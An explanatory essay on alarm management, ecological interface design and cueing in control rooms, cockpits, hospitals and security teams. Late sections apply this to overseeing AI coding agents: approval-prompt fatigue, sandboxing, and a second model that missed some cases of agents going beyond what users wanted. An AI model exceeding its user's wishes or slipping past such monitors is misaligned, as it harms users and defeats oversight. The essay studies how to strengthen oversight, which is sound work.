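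Evidence from nuclear power shows more specifically when these displays help. Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, recruited six licensed crews from a plant identical to the one in their simulator. They analysed the work of each crew's turbine operator, who used three kinds of display over six scenarios. The traditional displays copied the plant's original wall panels. The advanced displays kept the same diagrams but added small trend graphs and some graphics that combined several readings into one shape. The ecological displays followed the abstraction hierarchy. All three had the same alarms.

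The plant's written procedures covered the fault in half the scenarios, and in the rest the operators had to work out what to do themselves. Each scenario ran for 5 to 10 minutes before the first alarm, then for about half an hour while the crew dealt with the fault. An expert observer awarded up to three points for each action on a list that specialists had agreed on in advance.

After adjusting for how hard the operators found the work, Lau and colleagues found a clear advantage for the ecological displays only before the first alarm, when the procedures didn't cover the fault. Elsewhere the displays differed little, and averaged over all the conditions, the type of display had no detectable effect. The combined effect of display, scenario and phase was statistically significant (F = 6.08, p = 0.02) and accounted for 12 percent of the variation in scores.

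The theory had also predicted a benefit after the alarm, because the hierarchy is supposed to help operators solve unfamiliar problems. But a gain before the alarm is particularly useful, because operators then have no other prompt to look for a fault. Each average comes from only six scores, since each operator met each combination of display, phase and fault type once. Operators earned points for good strategy and quick responses as well as for noticing faults, so the scores can't be converted into a hit rate.

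Catherine Burns and colleagues found a similar division when they measured situation awareness, meaning how well the operators understood the state of the plant. The ecological displays improved awareness when operators could not rely on procedures, but not when they could.

*Designing for Adaptation* discusses a drawback of realistic trials. In a running simulation, researchers can show that one group did better but have trouble establishing which feature of the display caused the difference. This is partly because operators change the plant as they work, so two people who respond differently to the same fault soon face different situations.

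Bennett and Flach (2019), in *Ecological Interface Design*, reviewed some thirty years of this research. They found that ecological displays had been remarkably successful in work governed by physical laws, such as process control. Researchers had largely ignored work that depends on human intentions, such as searching for information, so the review offers little evidence either way on whether the displays help there. This gap matters to anyone who hopes to monitor AI agents with these displays. An agent's spending and disk use have to add up, but no conservation law connects its actions to what the user wanted.

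### Keeping aircraft apart

Air traffic control has both kinds of constraint. Aircraft obey the laws of motion, and people set the distance they must keep from each other. Bijsterbosch (2015), in *Ecological Interface Design*, studied the solution space diagram, a display that researchers at Delft University of Technology had developed. It shows a controller which speeds and headings would keep an aircraft far enough from others.

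The diagram surrounds every other aircraft with a protected zone 5 nautical miles in radius. If aircraft B is 30 miles from aircraft A, then B's protected zone, seen from A, lies within a cone that extends arcsin(5/30), or about 9.6 degrees, to either side of B. If A's velocity relative to B points into that cone and neither aircraft changes course, they will come within 5 miles of each other.

But controllers give instructions as speeds and headings, not relative velocities, so the diagram shifts the whole cone by B's velocity. The controller can then compare the cone directly with A's own speed and heading. Two circles mark A's minimum and maximum speeds. Any point between the circles and outside all the cones is a safe instruction.

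This saves the controller a calculation for every pair of aircraft, but it makes an error in the data hard to see. Suppose the system places B 5 miles to the left of its true position. The cone swings left by about 9.5 degrees, and its right-hand edge points straight at B's true position. A relative course just outside that edge looks safe on the screen but leads almost directly to a collision.

Bijsterbosch tested whether people would detect sensor failures more often if the display made the links between levels of the hierarchy explicit. These links let a controller trace a constraint back to the data beneath it. Sixteen people directed simulated traffic using versions of the diagram with and without the links. With the links, they detected sensor failures better, particularly in complex traffic, and took longer to respond to the system's advice. Bijsterbosch takes the longer times as a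 sign that they were using the links to check the advice. Both versions were ecological displays, so the experiment doesn't show how either would compare with an ordinary radar screen.

### Bad sensors and missing constraints

How a bad sensor affects ecological displays is a long-standing concern, and Bijsterbosch presents the arguments on both sides. These displays show several constraints at once, so a faulty reading should visibly violate at least one of them. But they are also vivid and easy to read, and operators may mistake what they show for the actual state of the plant. Some control engineers conclude that software should do all the diagnosis of sensor faults. Supporters of ecological displays reply that such software handles only the failures its designers anticipated.

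In an experiment that Bijsterbosch describes, Dal Vernon Reising and Penelope Sanderson compared an ecological display of a simulated pasteurizing plant with a conventional diagram of its pipes and instruments. The plant had either a full set of sensors or only the minimum. People diagnosed failures best with the ecological display and the full set. The ecological display's advantage depended on how many sensors the plant had, so a company that buys the new graphics without the extra sensors may not get the benefit.

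This can happen with the leaking tank if the outflow has no meter and the software calculates it from the inflow and the change in volume. With 12 litres a minute coming in and the volume falling by 2 litres a minute, the calculated outflow is 14. The funnel is wider at the bottom, the line leans towards a falling level, and the level falls at the expected rate. Everything on the display is consistent, so the leak looks like a customer using more water. A constraint can reveal a fault only if the plant measures every quantity in it separately.

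The results of St-Cyr and colleagues are somewhat reassuring about random error, since their participants kept their advantage as the error grew. But an operator can see through random error by watching for a while, because the reading moves back and forth around the true value. Watching the reading doesn't help in this way when a sensor has stuck or always reads 5 too high.

Even with better sensors, an ecological display shows only the constraints its designer thought of, and Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledge that its users "have to trust the designer". In their shoe-tying example, the tension in the lace would help a person diagnose a break, but the panel omits it because nobody had thought it relevant. They answer that mass and energy are conserved whatever goes wrong, so a display of those balances should remain useful even in a fault that nobody foresaw. This is true of leaks and blockages,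 but a worn pump bearing can leave every balance intact until the pump fails, and an operator who has learned to trust the display may be slower to listen to the pump.

Designers also leave things out on purpose, because no screen has room for everything. *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (Van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018) describes one display that helps pilots avoid terrain and another that helps them manage a whole flight. The terrain display has to include the few seconds an aircraft needs to pull up into a climb. The designers omitted those seconds from the flight-planning display because they don't matter there. Each ecological display for vehicles has generally covered one time span, so a pilot who needs another has to look elsewhere.

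### High-performance graphics

Designing an ecological display requires a long analysis of each plant. Many companies have adopted a simpler set of rules, called high-performance graphics. *Operator Human Machine Interface Case Study* (2009), from EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, describes them in detail.

The background is grey and the equipment is drawn in flat, pale outlines. Bright colour appears only when something is abnormal, so red or yellow stands out. Older screens often use the same colours for pumps, pipes and normal readings. At the coal-fired power station that EPRI studied, red and yellow could each mean several things, some harmless.

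Important numbers also get a pointer that moves along a vertical scale marked with the normal range, the alarm limits and any automatic shutdown limit. An operator who doesn't remember the normal range learns little from a reading of 78.1, but can still see when a pointer is near the top of its band, and can check a whole row of pointers at a glance. To draw the bands, the designers had to ask what the good range was for each measurement, which nobody had asked about any item on the station's existing screens.

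Small trend graphs always appear beside the readings that need them. The old system could draw a trend on request, but operators told EPRI that they had no time to set one up in an emergency. The screens form four levels: an overview of everything one operator controls, then screens for running a unit, examining part of it in detail, and troubleshooting.

These rules make it easier to see that a reading has left its range, but they don't by themselves show that two readings contradict each other. In the leaking tank, the inflow, outflow and volume would all stay within their normal bands for most of the 50 minutes, and the screen would remain grey. A trend graph would help by showing the volume falling, but the operator would still have to remember that it should be rising.

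The best-known evidence for such graphics comes from an ethylene plant site at Joffre in Alberta, Canada. *Supporting Key Console Operator Interactions through the Control System Interface* (Errington, DeMaere and Wade, 2005) compared operators from two units there. One unit had traditional screens that each showed a single window. The other had a design by the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, a group of companies and universities led by Honeywell, a maker of control systems. This design showed several levels of detail at once, placed trends beside them, and reserved colour for abnormal conditions. The operators worked through matching plant upsets on their own units' training simulators.

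Errington's *ASM Outperforms Traditional Interface* (Chemical Processing, 2006) gives the main results of the study, in which 11 volunteers used the new design and 10 used the traditional one.

| | Traditional screens | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Events noticed before the first alarm | 10% | 48% |
| Average time to complete a scenario | 18.1 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Scenarios handled successfully | 70% | 96% |

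If the average times include the failed attempts, each operator succeeded about 2.3 times per hour with the traditional screens and 5.4 times with the new ones, so throughput more than doubled while failures fell from 30 percent to 4 percent. The difference in time is unlikely to be due to chance. Errington and colleagues tested it at a lenient 80 percent confidence level, but their result (F = 11.7, with 21 operators) has a p-value of about 0.003, which would pass a much stricter test.

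It is hard to tell what caused the difference. The operators came from two units and were not randomly assigned to a display. One unit started production in 2000, about twenty years after the other, and its operators had trained extensively on simulators before it opened. The researchers tested everyone's plant knowledge and judged the groups equally skilled, but that test can't rule out differences in the plants or in how comfortable people were with a simulator. The new design also changed the windows, trends, colours and navigation together, so the study can't show which of them helped.

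The people who ran the study also had an interest in its result. The consortium and the plant's owner, NOVA Chemicals, paid for it, and Errington's firm designs operator interfaces. Their estimate that the new design would save one plant about $800,000 a year holds only if the display caused the whole difference.

The EPRI-sponsored trial avoids the problem of comparing different groups, because each operator used both sets of graphics. Eight operators from a Nebraska power station each spent half a day on a simulator. They ran four scenarios with their familiar screens and the same four with new high-performance ones. Half of them used the old screens first. They had worked with the old screens for years and received a 90-minute introduction to the new ones.

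The new graphics saved no time in any of the four scenarios. The clearest difference was in noticing one fault, an air damper that stuck while the operator was reducing the plant's output. Six of the eight operators noticed it with the new graphics and three with the old. On the first attempt, when nobody knew what was coming, all four operators using the new graphics noticed the fault and none of the four using the old ones did. If the graphics made no difference, a split this complete would occur about 3 times in 100.

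The new graphics did not do better on every fault in the trial. Operators found a second stuck damper, on one of the coal-grinding machines, faster with the old graphics. In the hardest scenario, two operators missed a stuck turbine valve with the new graphics and one missed it with the old. Two operators let the unit shut down completely, one with each set of graphics. The trial compared many faults using few operators, so a single striking result could easily be luck.

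EPRI acknowledges that already knowing the scenario may have affected the results as much as the graphics did. The design being tested was also unfinished. The new screens did not show clearly enough when a valve or damper had failed to follow its command, which was the fault operators had to find. One operator caught both damper failures by reading the numbers and ignoring the moving pointers. The investigators redesigned the indicator afterwards. They came from PAS, the company that published the handbook on high-performance graphics.

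In *Evaluating Skill-, Rule-, and Knowledge-based Design for Control Room Operator Level 1*, Vargas (2015, University of Idaho) found that the choice of form matters even among displays that follow similar principles. Forty-eight experienced operators monitored a simulated oil process while also doing a second task. Each used one of three prototype overviews produced by design teams within the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium.

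The Calm Water display shows nothing for a reading in its normal state. When a reading deviates, a coloured tag appears, and its distance from the centre line grows with the deviation. The Heat Map uses coloured cells for present and past states, and the Visual Thesaurus uses gauges of different shapes with coloured outlines. In Vargas's results, operators detected deviations most accurately with Calm Water. They responded most slowly with the Visual Thesaurus and found it the most demanding, although it somewhat improved their awareness of the plant. These results support leaving normal readings off an overview if the aim is to catch deviations, though operators may then learn less about the rest of the plant.

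In 2017, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory tested what an overview screen adds to new digital controls by having one crew of three licensed nuclear operators start up a simulated turbine three times. The crew took 42 minutes and 49 seconds with the plant's existing analogue panel, 38 minutes and 24 seconds with digital controls, and 34 minutes and 44 seconds with the same digital controls and an overview screen. They used the displays in that order, so they had more practice before each new one. The researchers doubt that practice explains much of the difference, since the crew had already rehearsed the startup thoroughly at their own plant, but they could not check this with a single crew.

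A startup is also a planned task, and the times don't show whether the crew would have noticed a fault sooner. The crew's ratings of workload and situation awareness did not differ significantly between the three versions. Despite their faster times, the operators preferred the old analogue panel, and their comments suggested that this was mostly because they were used to it. EPRI had noticed something similar in Nebraska, where operators who had just used the old screens could suggest almost no improvements to them, while those who tried the new screens before returning to the old ones suggested many.

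## How many alarms can one operator handle, and what does prioritizing them hide?

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and lightning started a fire in one of its units. Operators shut down most of the affected plant but kept the catalytic cracker running. About five hours later, roughly 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped from the cracker's flare system and exploded. According to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), a valve had stuck shut while the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept filling the vessel behind it until liquid overflowed into the flare system, which could not handle it, and a pipe broke.

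The operators had no overview of the mass balance. In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every two to three seconds. *Improved Process Performance Using “Best Practices” in Alarm Management* (Hewitt and Andow, 2009) quotes the investigators as saying that the warnings that mattered were "lost in the plethora of instrument alarms".

The alarm priorities were little use for deciding what to deal with first. HSE found that the system displayed 87 percent of its 2,040 alarms as high priority, although many of them only gave information.

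### How engineers cut and rank alarms

A small process unit may have 5,000 alarms or more and a refinery complex 250,000, according to Hewitt and Andow. Each alarm on an old panel needed its own lamp and wiring, but an engineer can add one to a computerized control system in moments, and adding it feels safer than leaving it out.

Engineers start to undo this with rationalization, in which a team asks what the operator should do about each alarm, how soon, and what will happen if nobody does it. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* sets the same test. Every alarm should have a defined response, and the operator should have time to carry it out. If there is nothing to do, the team deletes the alarm or sends the event to a log. Few alarms may pass this test, since operators in a 1983 study by Kragt and Bonten acted on only 7 percent of the alarms they received.

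The team also repairs alarms that go off too easily. VanCamp (2016), in *Alarm Management By the Numbers*, reports that in many control systems ten sources out of thousands produce about 80 percent of all alarms. Often the cause is a reading that hovers at its limit. If a tank's alarm sounds at 80 percent full and clears at 79.9, ripples on the surface can set it off several times a minute. The team can prevent these repeats by having the alarm clear only below 78 percent.

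Each remaining alarm then gets a priority, based on how bad the consequence would be and how much time the operator has to prevent it. The usual advice is that about 80 percent of the alarms an operator receives should be low priority, 15 percent medium and 5 percent high.

Three other remedies work while the plant is running:

- Suppression by plant state hides alarms that mean nothing in the current conditions. When operators stop a pump for maintenance, low flow in its outlet pipe is normal, so the software keeps that alarm quiet until the pump restarts.
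- Grouping by likely cause puts related alarms under one heading. A pump that fails unexpectedly can set off a pump alarm, a low-flow alarm and a low-pressure alarm. The operator sees "pump failed" and can open the other two underneath it.
- Shelving lets an operator hide a nuisance alarm for a fixed period, for instance while a technician replaces a faulty sensor. The alarm comes back when the time runs out, in case everyone has forgotten about it.

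Each of these can hide a real problem if the software or the operator is wrong about the plant. At Milford Haven, a rule based on the valve's indicated position would have treated the valve as open.

### Where the rate targets come from

Two documents set the usual limits on how many alarms an operator should receive: EEMUA's Publication 191 and the International Society of Automation's standard ISA-18.2. EEMUA, a British association of companies that use industrial equipment, first published its guide in 1999 and released the fourth edition, *Alarm Systems*, in 2024. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* gives the main targets from both documents.

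| Alarms per ten minutes | EEMUA 191 (1999) | ISA-18.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running | Under 1 is the goal, 2 is manageable, 5 is probably too many | 1 to 2 |
| After an upset | Under 10 is manageable, over 20 is hard to cope with | Under 10 |

These numbers came from industry norms and experience, not from experiments on when operators begin to miss things. Metzger writes in *ASM Alarm Management Guidelines and ISA-18.2* that EEMUA based its targets on a study of industry norms. VanCamp, who sells alarm software for the control-system maker Emerson, attributes the published targets largely to the practical experience of companies on the committees and calls for more research to validate them.

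Researchers later tested EEMUA's limits. In 2004 Reising, Downs and Bayn used models of human performance to study how operators respond to alarms. The Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, which sponsored the work, concluded that the limits were about right for an operator's workload. The Center for Operator Performance, another industry consortium, commissioned experiments at Louisiana State University and concluded that the limits were conservative.

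In the first Louisiana experiment, students handled alarms on a pipeline simulator for ten minutes at a time. They responded equally fast at 1, 2, 5 and 10 alarms per ten minutes but more slowly at 20. Grouping the alarms by priority reduced the delay. In the second experiment, refinery operators and pipeline controllers worked for an hour at rates from 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes. They averaged 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, when alarms began to queue.

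These times can be used to calculate a time budget like Senders's for dials. Fifteen alarms at 19 seconds each take 285 of the 600 seconds in ten minutes, a little under half. Thirty alarms at 26 seconds each take 780 seconds, so the operator falls three minutes further behind every ten minutes. At 26 seconds per alarm, each of the two operators at Milford Haven would have needed about an hour to handle their share of the 275 alarms.

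The professionals in the simulator only had to answer alarms. Real operators also adjust the plant, talk to colleagues in the field and look for faults that have not yet set off an alarm, so a limit from the simulator is too high for a control room. The article also reports only response times, not how often people chose the right response, so its estimate of 23 alarms in ten minutes may include alarms that were not handled correctly.

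Plants have found the target for normal running much easier to meet than the one for upsets. The Abnormal Situation Management Consortium collected 90 months of data from 37 operators' consoles, and the average rate was 2.3 alarms per ten minutes. But Hewitt and Andow report that every console reached ten or more in ten minutes at some point, and 60 percent passed 100 at least once. Peak rates had little to do with how thoroughly the plant had rationalized its alarms, probably because plants rationalize alarms one by one, while a flood comes from many individually reasonable alarms going off together.

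An average alarm rate can hide floods. In one plant that VanCamp describes, the operator received an average of 16.5 alarms an hour, above the target of 12 but below the level at which the plant would act. The rate was 100.7 an hour during floods and 7.9 at other times. By these figures, floods took up about 9 percent of the time but produced more than half of the alarms.

### Whether operators do better with fewer alarms

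Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (2021) describes a direct test in which eleven operators from a Canadian ethylene plant dealt with a simulated compressor failure that normally set off about 250 alarms. With alarms that adapted to the state of the plant, they received about five. In each run, the operators also had to find a valve that had stuck open while the display showed it as closed, almost the reverse of the fault at Milford Haven.

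Operators reported a substantially lower workload with five alarms. But between the first alarm and the operator finding the stuck valve, the plant burned off about the same amount of gas with either set. If the smaller set had helped operators find the valve much sooner, that total should have fallen. It did fall when software took over most of the routine shutdown and cut the operators' actions from about 120 to 8. The operators also knew that a valve would fail, so the experiment can't show whether 250 alarms would have kept them from suspecting it. Cutting the number of alarms by 98 percent made the work easier but didn't clearly increase throughput by the measure used here.

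Earlier studies had similar results. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, by Stanton, Harrison and colleagues, describes an experiment by Sanquist and Fujita in which an advanced display removed 80 percent of the alarms and coloured the rest by importance. Operators using it took more control actions and needed longer to bring the plant under control. Another team tested a logical alarm-reduction system and could not show any improvement. Stanton and colleagues suggest that redundant alarms help operators keep up with what the plant is doing, and that without them operators have to search for the same information.

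Their own experiment varied the speed of the alarms separately from the share that mattered. Forty-five people sorted scrolling messages into four kinds of target alarm and a non-target category. A message arrived every 1, 4 or 8 seconds, and 2, 6 or 10 percent were targets. People were worse at detecting targets when messages came every second, but the share of targets made no detectable difference. Only five people did each combination of speed and share, and targets were always rare, so the result is weak evidence that the share never matters. It does suggest that removing harmless alarms helps mainly by giving the operator more time for each one that remains.

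In an alarm flood, ranking alarms by priority may matter more than how many there are. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) had 92 people at the Polytechnic University of Turin, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, run a simulated formaldehyde plant after an hour's training. One group had unranked alarms and paper procedures. The second had ranked alarms, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth also had an AI system that suggested what to do. The study compared the groups in two scenarios with few alarms and one with a flood.

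Ranking reduced the error rate only in the flood (p = 0.034), where participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes until a colleague could repair the cooling. The group with ranked alarms also had longer "response times" in this scenario. Longer is better here because the measure is how long people kept the reactor under control, although Amazu and colleagues write as if it were a drawback. The error result is one of 31 comparisons between the two groups, and one or two of their p-values would fall below 0.05 by chance, but the longer time in control (p = 0.002) makes chance a less likely explanation. The group without ranking scored higher on "accuracy", but the paper defines accuracy as a squared error, so it's unclear which group did better.

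*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) includes notes on participants' behavior that are as informative as the statistics. Participants without alarm ranking tried one alarm after another to find the critical one, and some followed the wrong procedure as a result. During the alarm flood, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the others, but none managed to. Many in the AI group preferred the written procedures to the AI's suggestions. Some tried to follow both at once, thought the two conflicted, and stopped using the AI.

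### Alarms that are often wrong

Ranking alarms by priority helps only operators who trust the ranking. Barbara Drew and colleagues (2014) counted more than 2.5 million alarms from 77 intensive-care beds in San Francisco over 31 days. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, so a nurse with two patients would hear one roughly every four minutes through a 12-hour shift. Of about 12,700 heart-rhythm alarms that the researchers checked, 89 percent were false. In Berlin, Poncette and colleagues (2021) later found about 150 alarms per bed per day.

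People who know that an alarm is often false tend to respond to it about as often as it is genuine. James Bliss and colleagues showed this in 1995 with alarms that were genuine 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time. About nine in ten participants responded at roughly those rates, which psychologists call probability matching. The rest responded to nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

Matching, or responding to the same share of alarms as are real, is a poor strategy. Suppose 25 alarms in 100 are real and an operator responds to a random 25. She will catch about 6 real alarms and miss 19, and she will decide correctly about 62 or 63 times in 100. She would be right 75 times if she ignored every alarm, and she would miss no real alarms if she answered them all. If there is time, an operator can do better than any of these strategies by checking other readings before deciding.

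False alarms and missed events can cause different problems. Joachim Meyer, an engineer who studies how people use warnings, distinguishes compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is assuming all is well when it doesn't. False alarms make people slower to act. People should learn to check the readings themselves if an alarm misses problems, but they can stop checking if it seldom does. Operators at a plant with an excellent alarm system may therefore be the least likely to notice a problem the system can't detect.

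The two effects overlap in practice. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found in 2007 that a system prone to false alarms also made people trust it less when it was silent. Stanton and colleagues cite reports of people going further and regularly disabling warning systems in locomotives, aircraft and process plants.

Wickens and Dixon pooled 20 studies in 2007 and estimated that an aid becomes worse than none when its reliability falls below about 70 percent. That threshold can't hold everywhere, though many designers have used it as a rule, because an aid's usefulness also depends on how common problems are and on the mix of misses and false alarms. In the earlier example of 1,000 agent logs with 10 bad ones, software that flagged nothing would count as 99 percent reliable. Software that catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 300 harmless logs is only 69.9 percent reliable, yet it cuts the reading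 from 1,000 logs to 309. Its value depends on whether the team can accept missing one bad log and on what other work the 300 false flags would interrupt.

### Ranking in the cockpit

Aircraft designers have taken ranking further than most, because pilots have little time and some alarms can make matters worse. Certification rules divide alerts into warnings, which need an immediate response; cautions, which need attention now and action soon; and advisories. Warnings are red and cautions amber. On Airbus aircraft, a system called ECAM shows messages in order of urgency, with the steps for dealing with each. It also separates a fault from its consequences, so the loss of a hydraulic system appears before the list of equipment that no longer works as a result.

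ECAM also holds back less urgent messages when a pilot could do little about them or might react badly. On the Airbus A320, it withholds most cautions from about 80 knots on the runway until the aircraft has climbed to 1,500 feet. Stopping a heavy aircraft at high speed is dangerous, so braking hard for a minor electrical fault could cause an accident. The message appears a minute or two later, when there is time to deal with it. A take-off follows the same short sequence every time, so designers can suppress alarms more confidently than they could in most process plants.

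Qantas Flight 32 is a test case for ranking alarms when many systems fail together. Four minutes after the Airbus A380 left Singapore on 4 November 2010 with 469 people aboard, a turbine disc in one engine burst. Fragments went through the wing, cutting wiring and puncturing fuel tanks. David Evans, one of five pilots in the cockpit, later counted 43 ECAM messages in the first minute and about ten more after that.

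The first message reported an overheated turbine, and the crew reduced that engine to idle, then shut it down. They took about 50 minutes to work through the rest, roughly one message a minute, with more pilots than usual to share the work. ECAM put the messages in a sensible order, but its designers had written each procedure largely for its own fault, and some of the steps made little sense in combination. ECAM called for moving fuel to correct an imbalance between the wings, but the crew could see fuel streaming from the damaged wing and decided not to transfer any.

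The hardest question was whether the aircraft could stop on the runway. No message showed this, because it depended on the combined effect of damaged brakes, flaps, spoilers and reverse thrust. When the pilots entered the faults into the landing-distance software, it returned no result. They removed the settings for a wet runway, since the runway was dry, and the software then gave a margin of about 100 metres. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, has said that he stopped trying to follow everything that had failed and instead focused on what the aircraft could still do. The flight landed safely, but the crew had to work out the aircraft's overall condition themselves because the list of messages did not show it, and they had almost two hours to do so.

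### Security alerts and approval prompts

Companies now use software to rank or close security alerts before an analyst sees them. In 2025, Prophet Security surveyed 282 security leaders, whose organizations received an average of about 960 alerts a day. At ten minutes each, those alerts would fill 20 eight-hour shifts. The organizations never investigated 40 percent of their alerts, and 61 percent of the teams had ignored an alert that later proved critical. Prophet sells an AI tool for this work, so it has an interest in high figures, but few people dispute the general problem.

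AI can help analysts investigate alerts. In a 2025 trial by the Cloud Security Alliance, 148 analysts investigated two simulated alerts, some with an AI tool from Dropzone AI, which backed the study. Those with the tool finished 45 to 61 percent faster and were 22 to 29 percent more accurate. Since everyone received the same alerts, the trial could not measure what happens when AI closes an alert about a real attack before any analyst sees it.

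A team can estimate that loss by rechecking a random sample of closed alerts, but this is slow. Suppose the AI closes about 860 alerts a day and one in a thousand of those is a real attack. Analysts who recheck 50 a day will find one attack about every 20 days, and in that time the AI will have closed about 17. Finding few misses in a small sample is therefore weak evidence that the AI misses few attacks.

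Coding agents produce a different sort of alert. They stop and ask the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its agent, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of these prompts. Most of the requests may well be harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But a person who almost always approves has little reason to keep reading the prompts, and the low-prevalence effect suggests that the rare dangerous command will then get through.

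The remedies resemble those in a control room. In October 2025 Anthropic described a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can work freely but can't reach other files or the wider internet. In the company's own use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 percent. Like good alarm rationalization, it removes requests that don't need a decision, and it still limits the damage if the agent makes a mistake.

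Another approach lets a second AI model decide which actions to block. In Anthropic's 2026 tests of such a system, the model blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions but missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. The system would provide worse oversight than a person who reads each prompt properly, but it would catch most of the unwanted actions that a person who approves everything lets through.

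Many users rely less on approval prompts as they gain experience. Anthropic found in early 2026 that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble, which makes them more dependent on what the display shows.

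### What a ranked list leaves out

Early warnings tend to get low priority because engineers consider how much time the operator has to respond. A tank may set off a low-priority alarm at 80 percent full, half an hour before it overflows, and a high-priority one at 95 percent. If the operator puts off the first alarm to handle more urgent ones, the time that justified its low priority runs out. The professionals in the Louisiana experiment did this, answering high- and medium-priority alarms promptly by spending less time on low-priority ones. Fixed priorities don't change as an alarm's deadline approaches, but a list could raise the alarm's rank.

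Sorting by priority also hides the order in which things happened. Suppose a pump stops, and the operator has alarms for low inlet pressure, low outlet flow and the pump itself. A list sorted by priority looks the same whichever came first, but the order helps her find the cause. If the inlet pressure fell first, the pump probably ran short of liquid and shut down, and restarting it could wreck it. If the pump stopped first, she should look for an electrical or mechanical fault.

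Older displays had similar problems. Stanton and colleagues point out that a wall panel shows where each alarm is, but doesn't show which came first once the operator has acknowledged them. A scrolling list shows the order but not the location, and older entries disappear off the screen. Even when all the information is visible, people may use little of it. Stanton and colleagues cite a 1972 study in which skilled operators facing seven simultaneous alarms never seemed to use more than four and often used only one. This may be efficient for recognizing a familiar fault, but it is risky with an unfamiliar one.

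The most serious thing that prioritizing hides is a combination of alarms, because each alarm can be unimportant on its own. For example, one employee's account might trigger three security alerts: a login at an odd hour, a new rule that forwards email, and a large download. If about one account in a thousand is under attack, and each event is ten times as likely on an attacked account as on a normal one, any one alert raises the chance of an attack to about 1 percent. All three together raise it to about 50 percent, if the events are otherwise independent. A triage system that scores alerts separately and closes everything below 5 percent will close all three. To catch the combination, the system has to keep alerts that look harmless when they arrive and group them by account before ranking them.

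## Does highlighting suspicious items help, and what happens to the ones not highlighted?

Cueing marks suspicious items without moving them, whereas a ranked list changes their order. The mark may be a circle around a spot on an X-ray or a coloured band behind a line of code.

Highlighting works because searching is slow. Checking a 200-sentence report for errors at ten seconds a sentence takes about 33 minutes. If software highlights 20 sentences, checking only those takes under four minutes. But suppose 10 sentences are wrong and the highlights cover 7 of them. A reader who stops after the highlights misses the other three. A reader who continues is looking for 3 errors in the remaining 180 sentences instead of 10 in 200, which is likely to strengthen the low-prevalence effect.

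If the software marks a share s of the real problems, then

hit rate = s × (hit rate on marked problems) + (1 − s) × (hit rate on unmarked problems).

Suppose reviewers find 70 percent of problems unaided, and highlighting raises this to 90 percent for highlighted problems but lowers it to 50 percent for the rest. Software that highlights 75 percent of problems would then raise the overall share found to 80 percent, while software that highlights only 40 percent would lower it to 66 percent. Even with the better software, reviewers would find only 50 percent of any kind of problem it never highlights, down from 70 percent.

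### Marking, ranking and removing

Software can direct a person's attention in several ways, with different consequences for the problems it overlooks.

| Design | What the software does | What it can save | What happens to a problem it overlooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking | Points to places within an item that a person reads anyway | Searching time within the item | It stays on the screen, but the person may not look there |
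| Ranking | Orders whole items, or assigns more readers to some | Effort on low-ranked items | Someone sees it late, briefly or without a second opinion |
| Removing | Closes items without showing them to anyone | Whole readings | Nobody sees it |

Many products combine these, which makes it easy to credit the marks with hours that another part of the system saved.

### Targets without a cue

In military simulation experiments published in 1999, Michelle Yeh, Christopher Wickens and Jacob Seagull had people search terrain for hidden targets while also monitoring a display. The software cued some of the expected targets, such as soldiers, by pointing to them. Occasionally the scene also contained a nuclear device, which was more important but was not cued. Cueing helped people find the expected targets but made them more likely to miss the device.

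In *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* (Yeh and Wickens, 2000), 16 military personnel looked for camouflaged targets at two levels of scene detail. Half of them steered through the terrain themselves. The cues were either always right or right 75 percent of the time. Yeh's dissertation from this work, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000), again found better detection of expected targets and less attention to unexpected ones, and the strength of the effect depended on how reliable the cues were.

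In 2012, Trafton Drew, Corbin Cunningham and Jeremy Wolfe tracked the eyes of 47 observers, who were not radiologists, as they searched for a target in visual noise. Some had software that marked 75 percent of the targets and 10 percent of the harmless shapes. In the first experiment, the marks showed where a target might be. Observers with marks told targets from harmless shapes better overall, but they missed unmarked targets more often than comparable targets in blocks without any marks.

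In the second experiment, marks meant to help observers judge what a shape was brought no benefit and did no significant harm. Observers with marks looked at less of the image in both experiments. Much of both the benefit and the harm of cueing therefore seems to come from people skipping part of the search, which saves time but makes them miss unmarked targets in the part they skip.

*Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness* (2024), a doctoral thesis at Flinders University, found the same drawback in several experiments, including one in virtual reality. Cues relevant to the task made people worse at finding targets that weren't cued, while irrelevant cues mostly added clutter.

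### Early computer-aided detection

Breast cancer screening offers much larger trials. Radiologists examine X-rays of women, about five in a thousand of whom turn out to have cancer. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots on these X-rays. CAD spread quickly after Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for it in 2002. By 2008 radiologists used it for 74 percent of Medicare screening mammograms (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*).

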